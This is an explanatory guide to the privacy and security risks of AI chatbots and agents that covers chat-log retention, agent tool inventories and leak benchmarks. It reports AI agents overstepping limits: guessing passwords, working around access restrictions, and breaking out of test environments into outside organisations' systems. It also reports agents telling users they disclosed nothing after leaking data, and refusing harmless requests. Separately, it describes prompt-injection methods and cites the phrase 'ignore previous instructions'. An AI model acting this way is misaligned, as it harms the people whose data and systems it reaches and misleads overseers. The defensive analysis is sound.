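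Meta has since added a more private option, Incognito Chat. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), Meta says it doesn't save these conversations and processes them in a secure environment that even Meta cannot access. If this is true, Incognito Chat removes most of the risks above. But the system that should let outsiders check the claim has come under scrutiny, so users still largely have to trust Meta. Users who don't want to trust any provider can run a model on their own computers. Willison found in January 2025 that good models had recently begun to run on his laptop, an expensive machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

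### What people type, and how they weigh it

Zhang and colleagues studied what people tell ChatGPT, using 50,496 conversations from December 2022 to March 2023 that users had shared through a browser extension called ShareGPT. Software found what looked like personal details in about 30,000 of them, but such software also picks up names that have nothing to do with the user. The researchers therefore read 200 of the conversations, with 10,380 messages in total, and recorded whose details appeared in each. They deliberately favoured conversations with many personal details, so their sample shows what kinds of things people disclose but not how often.

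People disclosed details about themselves and others. In some conversations, users revealed more and more because ChatGPT asked, much as they would with another person. This makes it hard to stick to a decision made in advance about what to share. Our user may plan to mention only her six weeks of leave, but if the chatbot asks what the leave is for, answering seems natural and will probably improve the letter.

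The researchers also interviewed 19 users, who decided whether to disclose something mainly by how capable they thought the AI was. Many were pessimistic about getting their task done while also protecting their privacy, and two said "You can't have it both ways". Nearly all of them still took precautions, which reduced convenience and the quality of the answers to varying degrees.

One participant called the exchange of privacy for help a "fair game". Zhang and colleagues disagree, because most participants didn't know they could opt out of training, and several had mistaken ideas about how the system worked. They add that the benefit of disclosure is concrete while the risk is abstract. A user who asks for help with a letter gets a better draft within seconds, but if her message turns up somewhere years later, she may never learn how it got there.

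The study's nineteen interviews can show how people reason, but not how common each view is. The study is also from 2023, before chatbots had most of their present memory features. King and colleagues did not measure disclosure, but they give reasons to think that people now disclose more: ChatGPT had 700 million users by August 2025, and people can upload documents, images and recordings as well as type.

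### Shared links in search results

In 2025 some people found their ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. They had used a feature that creates a web page for sharing a chat with someone else. King and colleagues report that OpenAI posted these chats for search engines to index, and removed the feature after a public backlash. They found that Amazon was also posting chats shared from Nova for indexing, though it removed the user's name.

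Suppose our user had sent her sister a link to the chat about sick leave. She might have accepted the risk that her sister could forward it, because she trusts her. But once a search engine has indexed the page, a colleague who searches for Tom Reed can find it even if nobody forwards the link. Removing her name from the page wouldn't help much, since the text mentions her manager and her biopsy. Opting out of training wouldn't have helped either, because it doesn't affect who can read a public page.

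The conversations that Zhang and colleagues studied had become public in a similar way. The people who used ShareGPT may not have expected the public to see their chats, but the collection became a popular source of training data for other developers' models. A user can delete a link, and OpenAI and Google both let her manage the links she has created, but deleting a link doesn't remove copies that others have already made. If she wants to show her sister an answer, pasting the useful part into a message is safer than sending a link, though it takes a few seconds longer.

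### The chat logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, claiming the company had trained its models on the newspaper's work without permission. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would otherwise have deleted, so that the newspaper could look for evidence of copying. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that OpenAI called the order an overreach. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* says the court refused within days to reconsider or narrow the order. For the next few months, users who deleted a chat could no longer count on OpenAI erasing it within 30 days.

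OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, with some exceptions, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). But OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. A chat deleted in June 2025 might therefore still exist long after one deleted that November has been erased.

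The parties then argued over access to the logs. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, recounts that the news organisations asked for 120 million logs. They accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, but in October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this, reasoning that the other conversations were also relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with newspapers and books in general. People who had never asked ChatGPT about the news could therefore have their chats included in the evidence.

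In its objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) cited Paul Ohm's well-known law article on the failure of anonymisation. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He called users' privacy interests sincere but thought they were adequately protected, because the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details from it, and an existing court order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the material. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones the authorities had tapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

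The likely harm to most people was small, because any one chat was unlikely to be in the sample and lawyers looking for copied articles have little interest in a user's sick leave. Still, some users had deleted their chats, and a dispute they had no part in overrode that choice. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

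In July the plaintiffs complained of the opposite problem and asked the court to penalise OpenAI for deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In August, Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denied breaching a preservation order. At the start of November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

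The dispute gives any provider a reason to be careful about deleting chats, because erasing them promptly may lead to accusations of destroying evidence, while keeping them breaks customers' expectations. A user can avoid being affected by this conflict only by leaving information out of the chat.

### What to share, redact or leave out

How much detail a user should leave out depends on how harmful its disclosure would be and how much it would improve the answer. The choices below suit an adult who uses a consumer chatbot and has no particular reason to think anyone is targeting her.

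| Data | Likely harm if it gets out | Usefulness lost by withholding it | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text, such as a news article | Almost none, though her questions about it may reveal something | High: the chatbot can't summarise text it doesn't have | Share |
| Work drafts | Competitors learn of plans early; trouble with her employer | High for the text itself, low for names and prices | Redact names and figures, or use a business account if her employer has one |
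| Health questions | Embarrassment, or difficulties at work or with an insurer | High for symptoms and test results, low for her name and hospital | Redact whatever identifies her, and use a temporary chat |
| Client records | Harm to the client; a breach of confidence; perhaps a lawsuit | Moderate: an invented case with similar facts often works as well | Keep out |
| Passwords | Someone gets into her account | None: the chatbot can explain how to reset a password without knowing it | Keep out |

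Whether it is reasonable to type something into a chatbot depends on how much it could improve the answer, as well as on the harm it could cause if exposed. A stolen password can do a lot of damage quickly, but the user can change it in a minute once she knows, whereas she can't change her medical history. It may still be reasonable for her to discuss her health and not her password, because describing her symptoms honestly can get her a much better answer, and sharing her password can't.

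Client records are different because the harm falls mainly on the client, who hasn't agreed to the risk. An employer may allow staff to use them in a business account with suitable terms, but an employee shouldn't make that decision alone.

Leaving out private details often makes a chatbot less useful by a smaller margin than people expect. Our user could have written, "Help me tell my manager that I need six more weeks off on medical advice." She would have got nearly the same letter, and perhaps a better one, since she may not want her manager to read about the biopsy. She can add his name later.

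King and colleagues doubt whether anyone can fully anonymise chats, because the details left after redaction may still identify a person. If a user writes that she is the only vet on a small island, leaving out her name does little to hide who she is.

### Whether the user has really agreed

*Risk acceptance* means a decision, by someone entitled to make it, to go ahead with a stated residual risk. Most people who type into a chatbot don't know what the residual risk is, although Judge Stein's remark about voluntary communications treats typing as such a decision for legal purposes. People rarely read privacy policies, and King and colleagues cite an estimate that reading them all would take hundreds of hours. Even a conscientious reader can miss things, because for nearly every company the researchers found practices described in a secondary document but missing from the main policy. For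 OpenAI they had to consult six documents, and even the researchers found it hard to follow the terms across so many documents.

Defaults matter because most people never change them. King and colleagues criticise OpenAI for labelling its training setting "Improve the model for everyone", which they think is designed to make people feel guilty about turning it off. Chats do help OpenAI improve its models, but the label poorly describes what the user is agreeing to because it mentions the benefit but not the risk.

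Even a user who reads all of a company's terms learns only the current ones, which can change. In January 2025 Willison cited Anthropic as a company with a clear position because it told customers that it had never used their input to train its models. That August, Anthropic announced that it would start doing so for consumers who allowed it, and would keep their data for five years. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, as do King and colleagues. Anthropic puts more emphasis on the user's choice in its own account.

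Anthropic handled this fairly well for a change of its kind. It showed existing users a pop-up window, gave them until 8 October to decide, and applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats (Anthropic, 2025). Users who had chosen Claude because it didn't train on their chats could therefore keep it that way. But they had to notice what choice the window offered, and asking even one more question in an old chat brought that chat under the new terms. Meta gave its users no such choice when it began using their chats for advertising.

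Users can easily miss smaller changes to privacy policies. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists seven sets of changes that took effect between December 2024 and July 2026, most of them minor. According to King and colleagues, companies usually email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to secondary documents, which often contain the details about AI.

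A business contract is more dependable, because it can forbid the provider to train on the customer's data. Willison thinks a company with such a contract can be completely confident that the provider won't, although a court could still demand the chats. Consumers can't negotiate terms, but they can decide what to put in each message. Before sending something sensitive, a user can ask whether she would still send it if the provider kept it for five years and a stranger might read it. If she would, she is accepting a risk she understands reasonably well, even if she hasn't read the privacy policy.

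## What more is at stake when the assistant can act

A chatbot user decides what to reveal with each message, but someone who connects an assistant to her mailbox decides only once, and the assistant can then read messages she has forgotten about and messages that haven't arrived yet. Her assets now include everything the agent can reach, and also her authority, since the agent can send, pay, delete or publish in her name. A stranger who reads her message about the biopsy has invaded her privacy, but if he can also send email from her address, he can submit her resignation to Tom Reed.

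An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. It may misread a request and delete the wrong folder, or include something in a reply that the recipient shouldn't see. With or without an attacker, the damage depends on the agent's access, so it makes sense to begin by listing that access.

### An inventory of tools

The inventory has one row for each tool, listing what data the tool exposes, what actions it permits, whether anyone can undo them, and the worst case. The worst case follows David C's rule of imagining that the attacker has direct access to the tool. Neither the model's good sense nor an instruction such as "never email strangers" counts as protection, because both have already failed when a prompt injection succeeds.

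A limit that the tool itself enforces does reduce the possible loss. If a payment tool rejects any payment over £50 and allows ten payments a day, an attacker can take £500 a day, or £1,500 if the user needs three days to notice.

The table applies the rule to an assistant that handles mail and a calendar and can open web pages.

| Tool | Data it exposes | Actions it permits | Can the user undo them? | Worst case |
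|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Every message and attachment, including links for resetting passwords | Reading only | No, once someone else has the data | A stranger reads years of her mail and takes over her other accounts |
| Send mail | None | Writing to anyone as her | No, once the message arrives | He asks her relatives for money, or resigns from her job |
| Delete mail | None | Moving messages to the bin | Yes, until the bin empties | He hides her bank's warnings, or destroys her only copy of a contract |
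| Read calendar | Where she will be, when and with whom | Reading only | No, once someone else has the data | He learns when her home is empty |
| Edit calendar | None | Adding, moving and cancelling events; inviting people | Mostly, though guests will have seen the notices | He cancels a job interview, or sends her colleagues an invitation with a fraudulent link |
| Open web pages | None | Requesting any web address | No | He sends private data to his own site |

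Opening a page, the last row in the table, sends information as well as reading it, because the request goes to whoever runs the site and a web address can contain any text. If the assistant opens an address that ends in her account number, the owner of the site can find the number in his records.

Applied strictly, the rule makes almost any useful agent look alarming, but it estimates only the damage, not its likelihood. It is mainly useful for comparing rows. Someone who sees that the assistant could harm her far more by sending mail than by editing a calendar can ask whether she needs it to send mail at all.

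### Actions that nobody can take back

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state without too much effort or expense. The user can move a meeting back, but she can't make a recipient forget an email. Many actions are reversible only for a while. If the mail service keeps deleted messages for 30 days, she has that long to notice the loss and recover them. This is her protection time, and it drops to almost nothing if the assistant can also empty the bin. So it may be worth listing "delete" and "delete permanently" as two tools, even if the mail service offers them as one.

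ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and has permission to change files almost anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. The company can install a patch again, but the deleted logs may have been its only record of what else the insider did. A deletion that looks minor in the inventory can make other damage harder to discover.

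### How permissions combine

The table overstates the risk in one respect if each row is read separately. An attacker who gets the assistant to open the user's bank statement doesn't see the statement himself. He still has to get it out, and an assistant that can only read mail and answer its user gives him few ways to do so. (The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot did it by hiding the data in a link for the user to click.) If the assistant can also send mail, he can have it forward the statement to him. An assistant that could send mail but not read it would have nothing worth forwarding.

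The inventory therefore also needs rows for combinations of tools. Six tools make 15 pairs, but most add little risk. A quick way to find the dangerous ones is to match each tool that exposes private data with each tool that can pass data to someone else. Two of the tools expose data (reading mail and reading the calendar) and three can pass it on (sending mail, inviting people and opening web pages). That makes six routes by which private data could leave, or four if the send tool is removed.

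The attacker can also supply one of the parts himself. He goes to a shop where she has an account and claims to have forgotten the password. The shop emails her a reset link, which he can get through any one of the three routes out of her mailbox.

In guidance from May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies imagined a hijacked purchasing agent that shows the same effect. The agent could use its company's finance system, email and contracts. The company had granted this broad access to save trouble, and checked it only when it first deployed the agent. The guidance doesn't describe the fraud step by step, but it might work like this. If the attacker could only alter contracts, he could put his own bank account into a supplier's contract, but someone in accounts would still have to approve the payment. If he could only approve payments, a payment to his account would match no contract, and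 somebody might ask why. With both powers, he could change the contract and then approve a payment that matches it. He could also use the agent's email to reassure the unpaid supplier.

Companies often divide such powers between employees to make fraud harder. Giving them all to one agent undoes this.

In the same scenario, the company's other agents had come to trust whatever the purchasing agent produced. An inventory should therefore also cover what other systems will do at the agent's request. In another example from the agencies, an attacker compromises a scheduling component inside a customer support agent and uses it to reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A list of the support agent's own tools wouldn't have included refunds. Both cases are invented, so they illustrate how such an attack could unfold, not how often it happens.

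Data that reveal little separately can also be sensitive in combination. A calendar may show that the user visits the same address every Tuesday, and a web search may show that the address is a cancer clinic. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested six models on ordinary tasks in which a sensitive conclusion followed only from combining several tools' results. GPT-5.4 disclosed the conclusion in 86.4 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 88.4 per cent, although both could nearly always complete the task.

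### Using only the data a task needs

*Data minimisation* means using sensitive data only where the task requires it. In *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, Chaudhuri (2025) gives the example of an agent that should use her Social Security number to file her taxes but not to file her expenses. The agent may have access to the number in both cases, so data minimisation depends on how it uses that access.

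*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents follow this principle when nobody is attacking them. Its 246 tasks, such as posting a question or commenting on a colleague's code, take place on working copies of three kinds of website: a discussion forum like Reddit, an online shop, and GitLab, where programmers share code. With each task, the agent receives a long invented chat, email or note that mixes the information it needs with private facts it doesn't need. In one task, the agent had to approve a code change on the basis of a chat between colleagues. It approved the change, but its comment also mentioned that a colleague named Rachel would soon be away.

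A second AI model read everything the agent typed and counted a leak if any of the irrelevant private facts appeared. The researchers then repeated the test with a privacy instruction in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a model. The privacy instruction told the agent to use as little of the data as possible, listed kinds of sensitive information and included worked examples.

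| Model | Tasks with a leak | With the privacy instruction | Tasks completed | With the privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

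The instruction reduced leaks for every model, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed by two to six percentage points, mostly because agents refused harmless requests. Chaudhuri nevertheless said in a talk that such instructions "did not help very much". That is hard to reconcile with the totals, but it fits the results for some tasks. Most of the improvement came in tasks that involved writing new forum posts. At least one model leaked in 89 of these 96 tasks without the instruction, and in only 18 with it. For the other 150 tasks, the number fell only from 73 to 55. At least one of the worked examples in the instruction was a forum post, so the agents may have learned mainly to write discreet posts rather than to be discreet in general.

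Claude's low leak rate should also be interpreted with some caution. Claude completed only 12 of the 114 forum tasks, where most of the leaks occurred, and an agent that never posts has less chance to reveal anything.

### What later tests found

These models are now old, but newer ones still leak in harder tests. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents everyday requests in a simulated set of personal apps, and the agents leaked in 67.9 per cent of cases on average. Among the most capable agents, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14.0 per cent of the tasks it attempted and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3 per cent. A buyer who compares agents only by how many tasks they complete would learn almost nothing about how often they leak.

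Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested more recent models on 936 tasks across 11 applications. Leak rates ranged from 32.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The software around the model also affected the leak rate. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 per cent of tasks when the researchers ran it in a different agent framework.

Both teams searched for situations that had already made some other agent leak, so their figures are better for ranking agents than for predicting how often agents will leak in daily use. *CI-Work* (2026) found privacy violations in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of simulated office tasks, and significantly more when the agent was writing to someone senior than to someone junior.

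Agents are best at protecting data that looks secret. On average, the agents that Guo and colleagues tested leaked 17.1 per cent of the credit card details they were supposed to protect, but 76.5 per cent of the booking details and 84.7 per cent of the personal preferences. Booking details can be sensitive too, since a hotel booking shows when someone will be away from home.

Long use makes a leak more likely, because an assistant that answers mail every day has many chances to make a mistake. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided privacy violations in 89.5 per cent of single steps, but in only 52.9 per cent of whole sequences.

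The later evidence on privacy instructions is mixed but fairly encouraging. Goel and Gurevych tried three, and the most useful one made the agent name the recipient, and what was appropriate to tell that person, before it wrote anything. Across three models, this cut the average leak rate from 51.7 to 16.2 per cent. It also raised the share of cases in which the agents included the information the task required, from 63.2 to 86.3 per cent. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), by contrast, a privacy instruction made Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models leave out needed information more often, and GPT-5.5 still leaked in 14.5 per cent of its answers with the instruction in place. An instruction is so easy to add that most developers should include one. It shouldn't change the worst-case column, though, because an attacker who has taken control of the agent can override it.

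Users can help by giving the agent less personal information. *SPILLage* (2026) tested shopping agents on Amazon and eBay and found that removing irrelevant personal details from the user's request raised task success by up to 17.9 per cent.

This only works if the agent doesn't find the details itself. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) measured how often agents read data outside the scope of the task, whether or not they disclosed it, and found rates from 6.77 per cent for a small Llama model to 51.95 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Even if the agent doesn't disclose the data, it stays in the agent's working text, where an injection later in the same session can use it.

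*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a web form asks for something the user hasn't supplied. Suppose she asks an agent to return a purchase and tells it the item, the date and the reason, but the shop's form also wants an order number. A person might leave the box blank or look up that one number. The agents often searched her account, and then added other things they found there when the form suggested that more detail would help. The form contained no hidden instructions. Telling agents explicitly which sources to use reduced disclosure but also made them less useful. In a travel booking task, completion fell from 50 to 31.7 per cent. In a medical task, the agents disclosed nothing they shouldn't have, but they still opened the sensitive records.

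The user can't rely on the agent's account of what it revealed. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 4,663 sessions in which an agent had leaked something, and in 34.5 per cent of them the agent told the user in its final message that it had disclosed nothing. Some of these leaks involved no text. In one session, the agent opened a help page meant for Premium subscribers, which revealed the user's subscription to the website. It then told her it had used that information only internally. A log of tool calls would have shown her the request for the page.

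### An inbox belongs to more than one person

Most of what is in a mailbox came from other people. The bank statement is the user's own, but her landlord wrote his letters, and Priya's messages may mention Priya's health or children. If an attacker copies a mailbox with messages from 800 people, all of them lose something along with the user, though only the user chose to use the assistant.

The same can happen without an attack. One agent that Goel and Gurevych tested put confidential personnel information about three of the user's staff into an update for a colleague. The user would have faced an awkward conversation, but her staff would have lost control of facts that could affect their careers. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that, when asked to update a hiring manager on a candidate, included a sensitive record from the candidate's background check.

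In the tests by Cheong and colleagues, agents that completed a form submitted an average of 38.6 per cent of the tracked details about third parties, such as job referees, travelling companions and relatives. Many people would do some of this too. For example, agents filled in the family contact fields on a medical form almost every time, even when the website did nothing to encourage them. But a person filling in the form knows whether her brother would mind, which the agent usually has no way to tell.

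The inventory should therefore record whose data each tool exposes as well as what the data is. This may change little for a private mailbox, but for a doctor or a solicitor it can matter more than everything else in the table, because the worst case is then mainly a loss to patients or clients. A user who considers only her own losses will accept more risk than if she had to bear everyone's, and whether she may accept it for them is a separate question. Even people who avoid AI agents can't fully protect themselves, because their messages are also in the mailboxes of friends who use one.

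## Who could cause harm, and how likely it is

The owner of an assistant can see from its inventory of tools how much damage someone could do with it. She still needs to know who might do it and how likely they are to succeed. Sorting adversaries by what they can do helps, because their motives are hard to know.

### People who could steer or misuse the agent

The largest group is anyone who can write something the agent reads. For the mail assistant, that includes anyone who has the user's email address or can send her a calendar invitation, and anyone who owns a web page it opens or can comment on one. None of them has to break into anything or target her specifically. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports how the model was tested, Anthropic points out that one piece of text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s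 continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an attack may work without any input from the user. This could happen if the assistant sorts her new mail overnight.

Someone who makes a tool or extension for the agent is in a better position to cause harm than someone who writes to the user. The model has to read a tool's description before it can use the tool, so a dishonest maker can put his own text in front of the model in every session. The tool also receives whatever the agent sends it. For example, the maker of a free extension that looks up train times could write in its description that it needs the full message that prompted each search, supposedly to improve accuracy. He could collect much of the user's correspondence this way. He could also offer an honest extension for a year and then change it. The user does have more control over this risk than over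 incoming messages, because she chooses which extensions to add.

When several people share an agent, one of them may misuse it. An employee might ask the office assistant what a colleague earns, and the assistant may look it up without any prompt injection, because it has access to the payroll and he is one of its users. Developers test whether users can persuade a model to break its standing instructions. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra withstood 99.99 per cent of such attempts, but that resistance doesn't protect salaries if nobody wrote an instruction about them. Models also differ in how readily they refuse a malicious user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the company's agent tests, which Anthropic ran without its usual extra safeguards.

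Shared agents may also read messages from people who aren't entitled to instruct them. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*, a page on a site that lists benchmark results, shows that injections in a group chat succeeded every time against all five models tested. Fifteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is a reason to be careful about adding an agent with private data to a busy chat.

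The service provider can do more than any of these people, because it runs the model, can change it at any time, and may store what the agent reads. As with a chatbot, a careless employee or a court order can expose what the provider holds. The provider can also protect the user. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra with tools outside the company for signs that the model is misbehaving. This may catch a mistake she would have missed, but the monitoring system has to process what her agent is doing. Using a hosted agent therefore requires her to trust a provider, though she can choose which one.

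### Harm without an attacker

OpenAI tested how often its agents cause harm when nobody is attacking them. It put them in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and gave them ambiguous instructions, easily confused files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. Astra did something harmful in 3.4 per cent of cases, such as making an unauthorised payment or disclosing private data, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 18.8 per cent. With OpenAI's default policy on when to ask the user first, the rates fell to 3.0 and 8.0 per cent. The tasks were designed to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

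Some of this harm comes from overreach, where an agent does something its user never authorised in order to finish the task. Anthropic found that an early version of Opus 5 tried to guess common passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in other cases worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

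Other incidents were more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. These were tests of hacking skill, so they are weak evidence of how often a mail assistant would do such a thing. But they show that agents can break into other people's computers without an outside attacker steering them.

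Mistakes are easier to estimate than attacks because they don't adapt. If an agent mishandles one task in a thousand this month, it will probably do about the same next month, whereas an attacker looks for the one task the agent gets wrong and repeats it. Mistakes may also be more common. As an invented example, suppose an agent does 5,000 tasks a year and one in a thousand goes badly wrong, causing five accidents. If 20 attacks reach it in the same year and 1 per cent succeed, it suffers one successful attack every five years on average. However, most accidents do less damage than a successful attack, because an attacker chooses the most damaging action he can.

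The second half of this example requires estimates of how many attacks reach the agent and what share of them succeed. The evidence for the two estimates comes from different sources, and it is much weaker for the number of attacks.

### How often attacks reach an agent

In April 2026 Google published findings from a search for prompt injections on the public web. It used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly web snapshots, each covering two to three billion pages. Software first picked out pages with typical phrases, such as a command to ignore previous instructions. Google's Gemini model then judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it looked out of place, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

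Many of the real injections were harmless too. Some were pranks that told AI assistants to change their tone, and some website owners asked for particular facts to appear in summaries of their pages. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a small number of injections aimed at stealing data, and they were less sophisticated than attacks that researchers had already published. A few pages contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. An agent that browses the web is therefore more likely to give its owner a biased recommendation than to delete her files.

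Google also repeated the search on older and newer snapshots, and found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no totals, so readers can't tell from the rise how many such pages there are or how likely an agent is to open one. The archive leaves out most social media and all private email, where a mail assistant is most exposed. The search also finds only familiar wording, so it would miss an injection that a careful attacker had written to look like an ordinary office notice. The study is good evidence that crude attacks are common enough to find and that people are experimenting, but it isn't evidence that skilled attacks are rare.

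Security companies have made similar discoveries. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reports web-based injections in the wild. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers studies by Forcepoint and Google, and describes the web as slowly filling up with traps for AI agents. That is a rather dramatic summary of Google's results, since many of the injections Google found were jokes or advertisements.

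These cases don't show how many victims there have been, and adding them together would not give a rate of attack. The fraudulent emails that Barracuda found were attempts, and the Atlas agent's resignation letter and the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot were found by people looking for weaknesses. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's review had real victims, but the agents carried them out without an injection.

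The rate may also change quickly. Google expects more and better attacks because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work. An owner can estimate her own exposure better than any study can. A public email address that receives 200 messages a day from strangers gives attackers far more opportunities than a calendar that only her family can edit.

### What the developers' tests measure

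There are far more numbers on how often attacks succeed. Many come from Gray Swan, a security company that ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents with planted text (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The resulting benchmark has 28 scenarios, in which success means serious harm such as stolen data or an unintended payment. For Opus 5's system card, the testers used 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0 per cent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 per cent. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some, so this particular choice didn't favour Claude.

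OpenAI's September card for Astra uses the same benchmark but with 1,810 attacks, including newer ones. Within 15 attempts, Astra scored 8.5 per cent and Sol 27.0 per cent. Sol had scored 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's card two months earlier. The new attacks probably account for most of that increase, so Astra's 8.5 per cent can't fairly be compared with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent.

Even the ranking of the models can change with the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own results for attacks hidden in what an agent reads. Luna, a smaller version of GPT-5.6, had the lowest failure rate at 2.94 per cent, followed by Terra at 3.32 and Sol at 3.77. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Luna had the highest failure rate, at 43.9 per cent within 15 attempts.

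Anthropic also tests its models with attackers that refine their wording in response to what the model does. The table shows Opus 5's results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% of attempts; 4 of 40 scenarios |
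| Using a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | No successes |

Owners should look for the test result that matches what their agent does. Claude Mythos 5, for example, came close to Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attackers succeeded against it 2.6 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. But in the browsing test, 29.7 per cent of attempts against it succeeded when Anthropic switched off the safeguards.

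Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, because a real attacker doesn't usually know exactly how the target has set up their agent, and repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed. This is a fair point about a company's private system, but a weaker one about an assistant that anyone can buy, because attackers can practise attacks using their own account.

With safeguards, no attack succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios, which is impressive but doesn't rule out risk. If the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets, the share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). They aren't a random sample, and an attacker would look for a scenario that wasn't tested.

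Such results can also go out of date. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 system card, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. In the July coding test, 7.03 per cent of attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8. The models and tests differ, so the two figures don't measure a decline in security, but the later successes show that the February result didn't mean coding agents were now safe.

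Models are nonetheless getting better at resisting prompt injection. In the browsing test without safeguards, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 3.70 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September, did at least as well as Opus 5 in every injection test it reports. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 has improved too. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) still considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general, but thinks we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

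Some models have no comparable figures. VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents after Anthropic released its May 2026 card, and found no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models. Buyers therefore have less information for judging Gemini's security, though the missing test isn't evidence that Gemini is worse.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

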